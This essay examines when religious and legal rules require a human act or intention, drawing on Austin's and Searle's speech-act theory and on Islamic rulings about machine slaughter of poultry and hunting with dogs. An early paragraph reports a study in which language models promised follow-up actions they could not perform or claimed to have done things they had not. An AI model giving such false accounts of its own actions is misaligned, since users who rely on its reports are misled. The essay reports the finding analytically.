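# Which Morally Weighty Acts Need a Human Intention Behind Them

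## What a rule can mean by requiring a human act

Many rules in religion, law and public life give an act its effect only if a human performs it, or performs it with a certain intention. Religious authorities, courts and governments have had to decide whether an act counts when a machine cuts a chicken's throat, bakes unleavened bread for Passover, signs an official letter or makes a contract. Governments also debate a related question about weapons that choose their own targets, usually under the name "meaningful human control".

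Most work can be judged by its result, without asking whether a human intended it. A dish washed in a dishwasher is clean no matter who loaded the machine or what they had in mind, and anyone can check by looking. A machine that produces the words "I promise" is a harder case, because it is possible that nobody has promised anything, even if the words are perfect.

Chatbots routinely produce such words. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 293 requests for action after the conversation ended, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. In one condition, the models could not act later and were not told so. Four small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) then promised something that could not happen, or reported doing something they had not done, in 45.9% of their replies. For a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 4.4%.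 Engineers can fix part of this by adding a scheduler so that the reminder arrives, but its arrival does not show that the machine promised it, since an alarm clock also rings at seven without having promised to.

### Validity, permission and blame

Arguments about machines often confuse three questions: whether an act is valid, whether the rules permit it, and who is responsible for it. An act is valid if it counts as the kind of act it is supposed to be, such as a slaughter, a contract or a decision. A valid act can still be wrong, and someone can still be at fault for it.

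Under the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, a person who slaughters an animal on the Sabbath or Yom Kippur is liable to the death penalty, yet "his slaughter is valid", in the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 14*, a commentary for general readers, finds this perplexing, since slaughter is one of the 39 kinds of work prohibited on the Sabbath, and says the Talmud's discussion of the passage never really explains it. The ruling makes more sense if the Sabbath laws govern what a person may do that day, while the laws of slaughter govern whether an animal has been validly slaughtered. The Talmud adds, in the name of the early teacher Rav, that the meat may be eaten only once the day is over.

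A man with a living wife who goes through a second wedding has not married twice, as the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1962) observed in *How To Do Things with Words*. The second marriage is void, but he has committed bigamy by going through the ceremony.

Being responsible for an act is also different from performing it. A manufacturer may have to pay when its dishwasher floods a kitchen, even though the manufacturer was not washing the dishes. This distinction is harder to maintain for promises. Most philosophers who have written on chatbot promises treat the owner as the real promisor and the chatbot as a mouthpiece. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks this works only for simple cases. He imagines a household assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. If a customer orders chocolate through it and receives socks, the company owes the customer a remedy.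 But if the assistant agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't, and technicians find no defect, he holds that the company has broken no promise to the customer, and the device does not seem capable of owing anyone anything. He thinks we could either widen the notion of responsibility to include some machines or conclude that they do not really speak, and he prefers the first option.

The oven example depends heavily on a seller being able to blame a learning product's mistakes on its learning, which a court might well reject. Löhr's underlying point holds even if a court does. A promise consists largely in somebody owing something to somebody else, so we can't settle whether a promise is valid without settling who owes what. Slaughter is different, because the meat can be fit to eat regardless of who is to blame for how it was produced.

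### Standing, human force and two kinds of intention

When a rule calls for a human act, it may be calling for any of several things, alone or together.

A rule may require *standing*, the status a person must have for the act to count, such as being an adult, a believer, a priest or an authorised official. For example, a spectator can't send a footballer off by showing him a red card, because only the referee has that authority.

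A rule may require *human force*, meaning that a person's own action must produce the physical effect. Jewish law calls this *koach gavra*, roughly "a person's power". For example, a runner who takes a bus for the last mile of a marathon has not run the race, even though they reached the finish.

Some rules require a particular kind of intention. *Intention to act* is meaning to do what one does, whatever the further purpose. A man whose phone dials a friend from inside his pocket has not called her, because he did not mean to. *Intention for a purpose* is more demanding, since the person must also act for the purpose that the rule names. Jewish law calls this *lishmah*. For example, someone who eats nothing all day only because the shops are shut has not kept a fast.

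An act can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others, and using a machine affects them differently. It most obviously replaces human force, because a motor now moves the blade or the dough. The person at the controls keeps whatever standing he had, and he may have both kinds of intention as fully as someone working by hand. A rule that requires only standing and intention may therefore still be easy to meet with a machine, while a rule that requires human force immediately raises the question of whether pressing a button is enough.

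Requiring an intention to act raises its own difficulty, because one movement can fall under several descriptions. Suppose a technician presses a switch to test a motor, and the blade it drives kills a bird. He meant to press the switch but not to slaughter anything. A person who kills with a knife in hand usually intends both the movement and the killing, but a long mechanism between the movement and the result makes it easier to intend one without the other. The rule must then specify which act the person has to intend, which older rules may never have needed to do.

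### When the human element must be present

Rules also differ over when they require the human element. Some require it only at the start. A woman making a will needs a sound mind when she signs it, but the will still takes effect if her mind later fails. Others require it throughout, as when a lifeguard has to stay attentive for a whole shift. Still others require it again for each act, so a teacher grading a class's essays has to read and judge each one.

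These possibilities are hard to tell apart when work is done by hand. A person who does something a hundred times moves his hand a hundred times, and an observer can assume without thinking that he intended each act. On a production line, an operator presses a button once, and the line may run until lunch. Either his intention when he pressed the button covers all the later acts, or most of them have no intention behind them. An intention formed once and meant to cover many later acts is a *batch intention*.

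People accept some batch intentions but not others. A tenant who sets up a standing order at her bank pays her rent every month, even in months when she forgets about it. A man who sets his phone to send his mother an affectionate message every morning for a year has arguably had one affectionate thought, and she might be hurt to find out. The difference seems to lie in what the act is for. The landlord needs the money, whereas the mother cares about her son's attention on the day. Even when a batch intention is enough, somebody has to decide when it ends, for instance whether it still holds after the belt jams and restarts, or after a colleague takes over the shift.

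### Acts that exist only under a rule

Who or what brings about an outcome can matter even when the outcome looks the same, and the philosophy of language explains part of the reason. In his 1955 lectures at Harvard, Austin described utterances that do something instead of describing it, which he called performative. A person who smashes a bottle against a ship's bow and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" names the ship by saying those words, if the circumstances are right. Performative utterances are neither true nor false, but they can go wrong.

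They go wrong in definite ways. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect; the persons and circumstances must be the right ones; and the participants must carry the procedure out correctly and completely. If any of this fails, the act is what Austin called a misfire, and it is void. A purser who conducts a ceremony reserved for the captain has married nobody, which is a failure of standing. (An insincere promise is a different kind of failure, since the speaker has still promised.)

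Such acts can also be performed without speech. Austin noted that one can bet by putting a coin into a totalisator, the machine that pools bets at a racecourse, and he held that all ritual or ceremonial acts can fail in these ways. His account therefore also covers cutting with a knife or baking bread, if a rule gives the act a conventional effect. The totalisator bet is also an early example of a valid act that involves a machine, though a human makes the bet and the machine receives it.

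How much has to go on in the mind of the person performing the act? On promises, Austin distrusted appeals to an inward act behind the words, because they hand an excuse to anyone who wants to escape his word. His example is Hippolytus in Euripides' play, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. The American philosopher John Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, asked for more. On his analysis a speaker promises only if he intends his words to place him under an obligation, and if he can show that he had no such intention, he has shown that he made no promise. He cites Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character whose landlady mistakenly thinks he has proposed to her. (In the novel, the jury finds against Pickwick anyway.)

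The two views are closer than this suggests, because neither treats the words alone as sufficient. Austin allowed that accident or duress can undo an act, but he left those cases to the general theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a man who says in his sleep that he promises to climb the Eiffel Tower, and who has promised nothing. The remaining dispute is whether a speaker who is awake, and who chooses words that everyone recognises as a promise, can later defeat the promise by pointing to what was in his mind. The same question has arisen in religious law about its own formulas. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its discussion of promises, David Hume disparagingly compared promising to transubstantiation and holy orders, where "a certain form of words, along with a certain intention" is supposed to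 change the nature of a thing or a person.

Searle also distinguished two kinds of rules. Regulative rules govern behaviour that would exist without them, as etiquette governs eating, while constitutive rules create the behaviour they govern. Without the rules of American football, people could still carry a ball across a line, but nobody could score a touchdown. Constitutive rules often take the form "X counts as Y". Searle's later paper *Constitutive Rules* connects this with a distinction between brute facts, which can exist without any institution, and institutional facts, which cannot. It is a brute fact that the dish is clean and an institutional fact that somebody has made a promise. The machine's output is only the X in the formula until a rule makes it count as the Y.

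This distinction matters for any rule that says a human must do something. One of Searle's regulative rules is that officers are to wear ties at dinner, and a dinner without ties is still dinner. If the requirement of a human slaughterer is like that, a machine's killing of a bird is a valid slaughter, even though somebody has broken a rule. If the requirement is more like the definition of a touchdown, the killing is not a valid slaughter. The wording of a rule can leave open which kind of requirement it is, and interpreters then have to argue from the rule's purpose and from older cases.

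People make constitutive rules and can change them, so machines are not excluded just because they are new. Whether the rules of promising already admit machines, or should, is in dispute. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, starts from an emailed job offer that a language model may have written. Readers who require a human intention can no longer be confident that any emailed offer is an offer. He would rather drop that requirement and let the force of an utterance depend on what it contributes to the shared record of a conversation. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues instead that a commitment requires a position among parties who can challenge and sanction one another, and that greater capability does not give a machine that position. But he leaves open whether future institutions could, which is a large concession because it makes the exclusion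 of machines depend on how people arrange their institutions.

### Who decides what counts

Austin required an accepted procedure, and added that people can always refuse to accept one. In much religious law, no single court or legislature decides which procedures are accepted. Believers ask scholars, whose answers make up much of the record on machines.

A fatwa is a legal opinion by a qualified Islamic jurist, called a mufti, in reply to a question from a private person, a judge or a government. It can respond quickly to new circumstances. In 1504, after Castile had outlawed Islam, a fatwa allowed Muslims there to conform outwardly to Christianity and relaxed the requirements for prayer, washing and almsgiving. The comparable document in Jewish law is a responsum, a rabbinic scholar's written answer to a question, often one that earlier authorities left unresolved. A council resolution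 is a text adopted by a body of scholars. It may carry more weight than one person's opinion, but its authority depends on who recognises the council.

None of these religious rulings binds all believers, whereas a statute or court judgment applies throughout its jurisdiction. An act that a ruling calls valid is therefore valid only according to a particular authority. Another mufti may answer the same question differently, and the authority of rabbis varies between Jewish movements. Even within Conservative Judaism, a central law committee shares authority with each congregation's rabbi. One family may accept a ruling that a machine-killed chicken is lawful food, while neighbours of the same religion refuse to eat it.

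Each disputed act raises the same questions, whoever is ruling on it: which human element the rule requires and when, whether one intention can cover many acts, and whether the result still follows from the person's intention when a machine produces it. A tenant's standing order at the bank carries out her intention, because she chose the payee, the sum and the date, leaving nothing for the software to determine. If she instead tells a program to look after her bills, and it selects whom to pay and how much, it is much less clear that she intended each payment.

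## Machine slaughter of poultry in Islamic law

Under Islamic law, chicken is halal, or lawful to eat, only if somebody has slaughtered the bird validly. In *Mechanical Animal Slaughter*, al-Kawthari, a mufti in Leicester who follows the Hanafi school (one of the four Sunni schools of law), gives three conditions for valid slaughter. A sharp edge must cut most of the four vessels in the throat (the windpipe, the gullet and two blood vessels). The slaughterer must be a Muslim or one of the People of the Book, which here means Jews and Christians. God's name must be pronounced at the time of slaughter, an invocation called the *tasmiya*, usually in the words "Bismillah, Allahu akbar" ("In the name of God, God is greatest"). If any of the three is missing, the meat is unlawful.

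On a modern line, workers hang live chickens by the legs from shackles on a moving chain. The chain carries the birds head down through electrified water, which stuns them to keep them still, and then past a rotating blade that cuts their throats. Al-Kawthari gives a top speed of 140 birds a minute. The blade misses some birds or cuts them in the wrong place, so plants post someone with a knife behind it. *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter* (Ul Haq, 2012), a paper for a conference of American imams, puts the share of such birds at 5 to 10%.

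The machine makes the cut but can't say the tasmiya, and plants have dealt with this in several ways. IslamQA's *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter*, a fatwa that Faraz ibn Adam wrote in Leicester and the mufti Ebrahim Desai approved, is a reply to a questioner who had found six arrangements. Some plants omitted the words. Others played a recording, engraved the words on the blade, or wrote them on a nearby wall. In some, a person recited them near the blade, and in others, the operator said them once when he switched the machine on in the morning.

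Most of these methods fail under rules much older than the machine. The slaughterer himself must say the tasmiya, the naming of God over the animal. Al-Kasani, a twelfth-century Hanafi whom Faraz ibn Adam cites, held that the animal is unlawful if another man says God's name while the slaughterer knowingly keeps silent. The slaughterer must also intend his words as the tasmiya. If he sneezes as he cuts and says "praise be to God", he has not performed it, although the same words would count if he meant them that way. Al-Kasani adds that someone who says God's name only to begin a task has not said it over the animal. The tasmiya therefore requires an intention to name God over the animal, which a tape or an engraved blade cannot have.

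A person who recites the invocation beside the blade can have the intention, but he is not slaughtering the birds. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani saw a man doing this in a Canadian plant and objected that he neither ran the machine nor touched the birds. The man also could not keep pace with them, and dozens passed whenever he was distracted. *How is "Bismillah" to be said when slaughtering chickens*, from the Saudi-founded IslamQA website, quotes Usmani at length. It answers a questioner who described a British slaughter-room that employed five men to recite, and calls this a waste of time. The page also describes a quail farm in Tabuk, Saudi Arabia, where the birds passed a wall with the invocation written on it. When a visitor told the Saudi scholar Ibn Uthaymeen about the farm, Ibn Uthaymeen called the practice ignorance and told him to report it to the fatwa authority.

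The serious disagreement is about the remaining case, in which the operator says God's name once as he switches on the machine. He may be a Muslim who says it sincerely.

### Resolution 95

Writers on both sides cite *Animal Slaughters* (1997), Resolution 95 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC). Meeting in Jeddah, the Academy required the slaughterer to be a Muslim, Jew or Christian of suitable age and sound mind. It preferred slaughter by hand but allowed machines for poultry if the other conditions are met. The slaughterer must say the tasmiya at the beginning, and a recording cannot replace it. If he forgets it, the meat is still lawful. He may say it once for several animals, but he must repeat it after any interruption.

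The Academy gave almost no reasons for these rules, and two of them seem inconsistent. A bird is unlawful if the tasmiya is only played from a recording, but lawful if the slaughterer forgot to say it. Al-Kawthari's wording suggests an explanation. He counts a forgotten tasmiya as "effectively" pronounced when the person would normally have said it. He also quotes a saying of the Prophet, cited in the Hanbali school, that a Muslim's slaughter is lawful without the words unless he omits them deliberately. A manager who installs a recording has decided that no slaughterer will say the words, so they have not been forgotten.

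The Saudi-founded IslamQA regards the meat as unlawful even if the slaughterer forgot the tasmiya. On the usual account, the Shafi'i school only recommends the tasmiya, so the meat is lawful even if the slaughterer omits it deliberately. Usmani reads al-Shafi'i's own text more strictly, as not excusing someone who omits it out of habitual carelessness. On the usual account, a Shafi'i has little reason to care how many birds one invocation covers, but he still needs to know who slaughtered them.

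Jurists have given hardship as one reason for letting a single invocation cover a batch. Muhammad al-Ashqar, who sat on Kuwait's fatwa council, thought that a man slaughtering 1,200 chickens an hour by hand would be exhausted by having to say the words for each bird. The Quran says that God has laid no hardship on believers in religion, so the council accepted one invocation for a continuous session.

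The other reason, according to scholars who accept the machine, is that a continuous run is a single act, which begins when someone switches the machine on and ends when it stops. Hanafi jurists had long held that when the act of slaughter repeats, the tasmiya must repeat too. If a man lays one sheep on top of another and cuts both throats in one stroke, one tasmiya is enough. If he says it once and cuts them one after the other, only the first is lawful. One tasmiya also covers a handful of sparrows if he passes the knife across all of them at once.

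The hardship and single-act reasons lead to different rules. Hardship would also excuse a tired man slaughtering by hand from repeating the invocation for each bird, and the Kuwaiti council did excuse him. Saudi Arabia's Standing Committee for fatwas accepts one invocation for a machine run but requires one for each bird killed by hand, because each chicken is a separate entity. This ruling fits the single-act reason much better, although cutting 140 throats a minute, one after another, looks more like slaughtering the sheep in turn than slaughtering them in one stroke.

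In Resolution 95, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy also prohibited stunning poultry with electric shocks, because many birds die of them before the cut, but it accepted stunning with a mixture of carbon dioxide and air or oxygen. The usual slaughter line, which stuns birds in an electrified bath, therefore does not meet the resolution's terms, whatever the operator says at the switch. The Academy took up stunning again in Doha in May 2025, but its Resolution 263, *Stunning Birds and Animals Before Slaughter* (2025), only postpones a decision until there is more research. The 1997 rules on the slaughterer, the recording and the batch are unchanged.

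### Whose act is the cut?

The Academy treated the operator as the slaughterer without arguing the point. Faraz ibn Adam sets out the arguments of Hanafi muftis in South Asia on this question. The muftis start from a requirement that the strength and pressure behind the cut be the slaughterer's own, which is a form of the requirement of human force.

Mufti Mahmood of Pakistan held that the operator of the machine does not slaughter the bird. On his account, the electricity is there before anyone touches the machine, and the open switch keeps it out. Pressing the button only removes this obstacle (*raf' al-mani'*). The current then drives the motor, which drives the blade. Because the electricity powers the cut, he attributed the cut to the electricity and not to any human.

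Scholars on this side offer two comparisons. In one, a non-Muslim who is not permitted to slaughter holds a knife over an animal, and somebody grips his hand to stop him. A Muslim says the tasmiya and frees the hand, and the non-Muslim cuts. In the other, a knife hangs on a rope above an animal's throat, and a Muslim says the tasmiya and cuts the rope. In both cases, they say, the Muslim has only removed what held the knife back. They add that even if the cut were the operator's act, his part ends once he has pressed the button, and he is doing nothing when the blade meets the throat.

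Mufti Rasheed Ahmed replied that an obstacle exists only where something holds back a cause that is already present. The hanging knife already has weight, and the rope stops that weight from acting. In the idle machine, no current flows because two pieces of metal do not touch. Pressing the button joins them and so creates a cause that was not there. Lifting a metal plate that blocks a fire removes an obstacle, but in his view the operator is like someone who lays down fuel where a fire has stopped for lack of it, and so directly makes it spread.

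Khalid Saifullah, an Indian jurist, attributed machine slaughter to the human who starts the electric current. He distinguished the direct agent (*mubashir*), which performs an act, from the indirect cause (*mutasabbib*), which brings it about through something else. He relied on the maxim that when both are present, the ruling attaches to the direct agent. Here the direct agent is the current, but a ruling cannot attach to a lifeless thing, so it attaches to the human.

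All three arguments make the meat unlawful when the non-Muslim uses the knife, because he is a living person who makes the cut himself, so the slaughter is his. They disagree about the knife that falls when someone cuts the rope holding it. Mahmood rejects this slaughter, and Rasheed Ahmed agrees with him that whoever cuts the rope only removes an obstacle. Khalid Saifullah's reasoning leads to the opposite answer, since the weight of a falling knife is as lifeless as an electric current.

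Rasheed Ahmed's fire example shows that Mahmood was relying on two tests: whether the person removed an obstacle, and whose power produces the effect. The man who lays down fuel removes no obstacle, but the heat that burns comes from the fire, not from him. So Rasheed Ahmed may be right about the button without having answered the objection about power, because the force on the blade comes from the electricity supply.

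His own test also depends on details that seem irrelevant to slaughter. There is already a voltage across the gap in the circuit before anyone presses the button. One could call the gap an obstacle, or say with Rasheed Ahmed that there is no current yet. Suppose an engineer rebuilt the machine so that the motor ran all day and a brake held the blade still. Pressing the button would then release the brake, which is plainly removing an obstacle, so every bird would become unlawful even though the same man pressed the same button with the same intention.

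Khalid Saifullah avoids this difficulty, but he infers that the human operator must be the slaughterer because the current cannot be. It is also possible that nobody is. Islamic law recognizes many deaths without a slaughterer, such as when an animal falls from a height or is gored by another animal, and it treats the meat as unlawful.

Faraz ibn Adam quotes in a footnote a definition that better supports the same conclusion. According to al-Zarqa, a commentator on the legal maxims, a person is the direct agent if his act produces the effect without an intervening act by another choosing agent. The operator is therefore the direct agent, because a current is not a choosing agent, whereas the non-Muslim with the knife is one and so becomes the direct agent himself. This seems the most convincing argument that the operator slaughters, but it is not decisive. Al-Zarqa speaks of effects such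 as damage to property, and a person can be responsible for a death without having slaughtered anything. Someone could also accept the definition but reject the machine because they think slaughter requires the force of a human arm, a question that Jewish law took up in the case of a knife on a water wheel.

### An invocation for every bird

Usmani accepts that whoever starts the machine can count as the slaughterer, since machines are not sentient and actions cannot be attributed to them. But he doubts that one invocation in the morning is enough for thousands of chickens, because most jurists who require the invocation (tasmiya) want it said over a particular animal, with no significant gap before the cut.

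The rules in the Hanafi books are strict on both points. If a man looks over his flock, says God's name, then picks out a sheep and slaughters it without saying the name again, the meat is unlawful. Once he has said the name over a particular sheep, he may take a drink of water or answer someone briefly before slaughtering it, but if he has a long conversation or stops to sharpen the knife, he must repeat the name. Al-Haskafi, a seventeenth-century Hanafi, set the limit at what an onlooker would consider a long time. Faraz ibn Adam, citing Rasheed Ahmed's collected rulings, *Ahsan al-Fatawa*, reports a modern limit of half a minute to a minute. Rasheed Ahmed is the mufti who argued hardest that the cut is the operator's own act, but no ordinary run of the machine could meet his time limit.

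When the operator speaks in the morning, some of the chickens that will die that afternoon may not have reached the plant. Ibn Uthaymeen therefore required the operator to say the tasmiya over birds that are already lined up. If a thousand hang ready, one invocation covers them, and the next thousand need another. He expressly rejected the idea that one invocation covers every bird killed until the machine stops. Under his rule, the operator's intention applies to a definite batch of birds, which is easier to defend than an intention that covers whatever birds happen to arrive.

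The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India held two seminars on the machine but could not agree. Ul Haq reports that most participants accepted only the first bird killed after the machine is switched on. A few accepted none, because a machine, not a human, does the slaughtering. A group that included the academy's president and Khalid Saifullah accepted every bird killed until the machine stops. Those who accepted only the first bird said they would accept every bird if a machine with many knives cut all the throats at once. Ul Haq imagines such a device as a wheel with a bladed rim, large enough for hundreds or even thousands of chickens.

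Usmani considered relaxing the rule by comparing the machine to a hunting dog, since a hunter says God's name over the dog when he releases it. But he thought the comparison was valid only in cases of necessity, and he was not sure that factories were such a case. He offered the idea for other scholars to discuss and said he had issued no fatwa on it.

In a ruling that IslamQA republished, Siraj Desai, a strict South African mufti, considered a powered blade that runs only while a Muslim holds down a button. The plant used it for the few birds that its slaughtermen had missed. He allowed it if the operator cuts one chicken at a time, says the tasmiya exactly as he presses, and stops the blade before the next bird. He reasons that the slaughterer must have full control over the instrument, and he says that ordinary machine slaughter is unlawful because it lacks this control. A motor drives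 this blade, as in ordinary machine slaughter, so Mahmood's objection about power would rule it out too. Siraj Desai's ruling in effect depends on who decides whether the blade moves for each bird, not on whose strength moves it.

### Two hours on the line

Suppose a Muslim operator says the tasmiya once at 8:00, switches on a line that runs at 140 birds a minute, and switches it off at 10:00, after 16,800 birds have passed the blade. Assume the blade cuts every throat properly, any stunning is permitted and kills no bird, and 1,000 birds were already hanging on the chain at 8:00.

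| Rule | Lawful birds out of 16,800 |
|---|---|
| One invocation covers an uninterrupted run (International Islamic Fiqh Academy) | 16,800 |
| One invocation covers the birds already lined up (Ibn Uthaymeen) | 1,000 |
| One invocation covers one bird (al-Kawthari; most participants at the Indian seminars) | 1 |
| The operator must control the blade for each bird (Siraj Desai) | 0 |
| The electricity makes the cut, so no human slaughters (Mahmood) | 0 |

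The one-minute limit alone would allow 140 birds, but Faraz ibn Adam also requires an invocation for each bird, which reduces the number to one. Ul Haq discusses a two-hour run. In his closing list of conditions, he would accept all 16,800 birds if the operator intends every one and workers bring them all to one place before the start. But earlier in the paper he says that the birds must die simultaneously, which no existing blade can achieve, so it isn't clear that he would accept this run.

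Faraz ibn Adam cites a rule that when lawful and unlawful carcasses are mixed and at least half are unlawful, nobody may eat any of them. So where the table lists only one lawful bird, or a thousand, nobody may eat any of the morning's output unless the plant marks and separates the lawful birds.

An interruption matters only under the more lenient rules. If the belt jams at 9:00 and restarts at 9:05, the first 8,400 birds are lawful under the Academy's rule, and the 7,700 that follow need a new invocation. Those 7,700 are unlawful if the operator deliberately omits it, but presumably lawful if he forgets, since the Academy excuses forgetting. The excuse that covers one sheep when a man forgets the invocation would then cover all 7,700 chickens.

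The assumption of a perfect cut is also unrealistic. At ul Haq's rate of 5 to 10%, the blade would miss or wrongly cut 840 to 1,680 of the birds. To follow the rules, even a fully automatic line would therefore need a Muslim, Jew or Christian behind the blade to handle seven to fourteen of them every minute. He would have to slaughter each uncut bird with its own invocation and throw away any that had already died of a cut to the stomach.

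### Certifiers and national standards

Shoppers rarely see any of this. They see a halal label, and the body behind the label has already chosen among the rules.

The Standards and Metrology Institute for Islamic Countries (SMIIC), an OIC body, permits machine slaughter on stricter conditions than the Academy's. Its general halal standard, OIC/SMIIC 1:2019, appears inside PSQCA's *PS:3733-2022* (2022), the version that Pakistan's standards authority adopted with changes. An annex on mechanical slaughter requires the operator to be an adult Muslim, which excludes Jews and Christians. He may not use a recording of the tasmiya and must keep saying it for as long as possible during the operation. If he leaves the slaughter area, he must stop the line and switch off the knife. The label must also state that the slaughter was done by machine.

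The rule about leaving gives a practical answer to when a batch intention ends, because it ties the batch to the operator's presence. It also addresses the worry of Faraz ibn Adam's questioner by ruling out that someone might one day start the line with a click from an office. *Developing control points for halal slaughtering of poultry* proposes six checkpoints for producers, one of which covers the importance of intention, the cut and the equipment. Tying the batch to presence helps with inspection, because an inspector can see whether the operator is there and speaking but has to infer the intention.

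Pakistan adopted the SMIIC standard in 2022 but replaced this part of it. Its national annexure requires slaughter by hand and prohibits mechanical slaughter because Pakistan deems it non-halal. The annexure also bans all stunning, including for imported meat, and notes that the country's industry already works without it. The stunning ban therefore required little change from Pakistani producers, and it keeps out foreign competitors who stun.

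Malaysia moved away from machine slaughter less explicitly. The table of contents of Standards Malaysia's *MS 1500:2004* (2004) includes an annex of guidelines on mechanical slaughter of poultry. The next revision, Standards Malaysia's *Halal Food* (2009), deleted the clauses on the subject. Its foreword gives no reason, and deleting guidelines does not in itself prohibit a practice. The public draft of the following revision, Standards Malaysia's *Halal food* (2018), dropped the slaughtering process altogether, but it defined halal slaughter as an act of killing by a Muslim "with the intention due to Allah". A separate protocol from JAKIM, the government's Islamic affairs department, sets detailed rules for slaughterhouses, and Malaysia notified its trading partners of a revision in the WTO's *Draft Malaysian Protocol for the Halal Meat and Poultry Productions* (2024).

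In Britain, competing private certifiers disagree openly about machine slaughter. The Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) favours slaughter by hand, and its website carries al-Kawthari's article against the machine. The Poultry Site's *Islamic Scholars Reject Machine Slaughter* (2012) describes a meeting at which some 35 scholars unanimously rejected rotary blades. In response, the president of the rival Halal Food Authority (HFA) said that mechanical slaughter had become necessary and that some scholars were living in the past. The report also cites a survey of one week's production, which found that only 1.2 million of 4.7 million birds slaughtered as halal were killed by hand. The organiser of the meeting expected some companies to go to court if the authorities enforced the scholars' view, which seems plausible because about three-quarters of the market was at stake.

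Certifiers have a financial interest in the answer, because accepting machine slaughter lets them serve the largest plants, and rejecting it lets them offer worried customers a guarantee that rivals cannot match. Their quotations are therefore worth checking, though this interest doesn't make either side wrong. Halal Watch's *Truth*, an article by an American certifier, argues that the machine is a tool like a knife and that nobody says knives slaughter. It makes some serious arguments, such as that the Maliki school lets a Muslim fast the whole of Ramadan on one intention formed on the first night, which is a batch intention in an act of worship. But it also quotes Usmani's comparison with the hunting dog as support for the machine and omits the next sentences, in which he says that he is not certain and has issued no fatwa. It also presents ul Haq's conference paper as the official position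 of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America, which hosted the conference.

Several authorities on both sides would prefer to avoid the argument by replacing the mechanical blade with people. Usmani proposed that four Muslims take turns cutting throats as the chain passes, each saying the tasmiya, and he reports that a large slaughterhouse on Réunion did this without losing any production. Ul Haq thinks it would raise costs slightly and that Muslims would pay the difference. It would still be hard work on a line at full speed, because four men sharing 8,400 birds an hour would each have to say the words 2,100 times, and al-Ashqar considered even 1,200 too many.

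## The hunting dog, the arrow and the set blade in Islamic law

Usmani's comparison between the slaughter machine and a hunting dog draws on a separate, much older set of rules. Islamic law recognises two ways of killing an animal for food. If a person has physical control of the animal, he must cut its throat, which jurists call voluntary slaughter. If he cannot get hold of it, he may wound it anywhere with something sharp and let it bleed to death. *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter*, by Usmani, explains that jurists call this forced slaughter because the hunter has to kill from a distance. The species does not matter, so a hunter must cut the throat of a gazelle he has captured, and a farmer may shoot a cow that has run wild.

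The hunter may also send a dog instead of using a weapon. The dog picks out an animal, chases it and bites it to death, and the hunter may then eat the meat.

### The reports of Adi ibn Hatim

Many of the rules come from questions that Adi ibn Hatim, a companion of the Prophet Muhammad, asked about his own hunting. IslamContent, a website of translated hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), brings together several versions of the exchange. Adi explains that he sends his trained dogs, mentions God's name, and they catch game. The Prophet tells him to eat the game even if the dogs have killed it, as long as no outside dog took part. When the dog catches the animal, he says, "it is similar to slaughtering".

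If the dog has eaten from the game, however, Adi may not eat it. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 5476*, from one of the two hadith collections that Sunnis trust most, the Prophet's reason is that the hound "hunted the game for itself and not for you". The Quran permits what trained animals "catch for you", in the translation that *Ruling on Hunting in Islam* quotes. In another version of Adi's report, the Prophet says only that he fears the dog caught the game for itself. A hunter can't know whether his dog meant to catch the game for him, so he has to judge by what he can see, which is whether the dog ate from it.

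The catch is also forbidden if a strange dog may have helped kill it, and the reports give two reasons. In *Sahih Muslim 1929h*, Adi finds another dog beside his own and cannot tell which of them caught the game. The Prophet tells him not to eat it, because he said God's name over his own dog and not over the other. In *Sahih Muslim 1929j*, the reason is that "you do not know which of the two has killed it". The reasons lead to different results if Adi sees both dogs bring the animal down together. He then knows what killed it, so only the first reason still forbids the meat, because nobody said the name over the strange dog. Later jurists applied this stricter reason to people too. According to a Hanafi text in the notes to IslamQA's fatwa on mechanical slaughter, if two men slaughter an animal together and one deliberately omits the name, the meat is unlawful.

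Another companion, Abu Thalaba, hunted with a bow, a trained dog and an untrained one. He could eat what the bow or the trained dog killed if he had mentioned God's name. He could eat the untrained dog's catch only if he reached it while it was still alive and slaughtered it himself. With arrows, as with dogs, the hunter may not know what killed the animal. If Adi wounds an animal and finds it a day later with no mark but his own arrow's, he may eat it. If he finds it drowned, he may not, since the water may have killed it.

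### Six conditions for the dog

The Office of Al-Sistani's *Islamic Laws*, a manual for followers of Ali al-Sistani, the Shia grand ayatollah in Najaf, turns this material into six conditions for eating what a dog has killed:

1. The dog's training is good enough that it goes whenever its owner sends it and stays whenever he restrains it.
2. The owner sent it.
3. The person who sent it is a Muslim.
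4. He mentions God's name when he sends the dog, or before it reaches the prey. Forgetting is excused, but deliberate omission is not.
5. The prey dies from the wound that the dog's teeth made, and not from suffocation, running or fear.
6. The hunter does not take abnormally long to arrive, and he finds the prey dead or without enough time left to slaughter it.

The requirement that the dog stay does not apply once the dog is close to the prey and has seen it. The owner therefore needs control of the dog when he decides to start the hunt, but not during the last stretch. An archer is in the same position, since he cannot call back an arrow.

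The rule on sending the dog is much stricter. If the dog goes after prey on its own and kills it, the meat is unlawful. Al-Baghawi, a scholar who died in 1122, reported that the whole community agreed on this, according to *Hunting Dog Catching Prey on Its Own*. Sistani adds a harder case, in which the dog sets off by itself and then runs faster because its owner calls to it to hurry. He still tells his followers not to eat the prey, though only as an "obligatory precaution", a term Shia jurists use when they require the safer course without giving a definite ruling.

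Sistani gives no reason for this. The call does have an effect, since in his example the dog speeds up when it hears it. A plausible explanation is that the owner is only helping with a hunt that the dog began for itself. He approves of the hunt, and may even make it succeed, but he didn't decide to start it. The timing rules support this reading, because the owner may still say God's name once the dog is running, but sending it at that point doesn't count.

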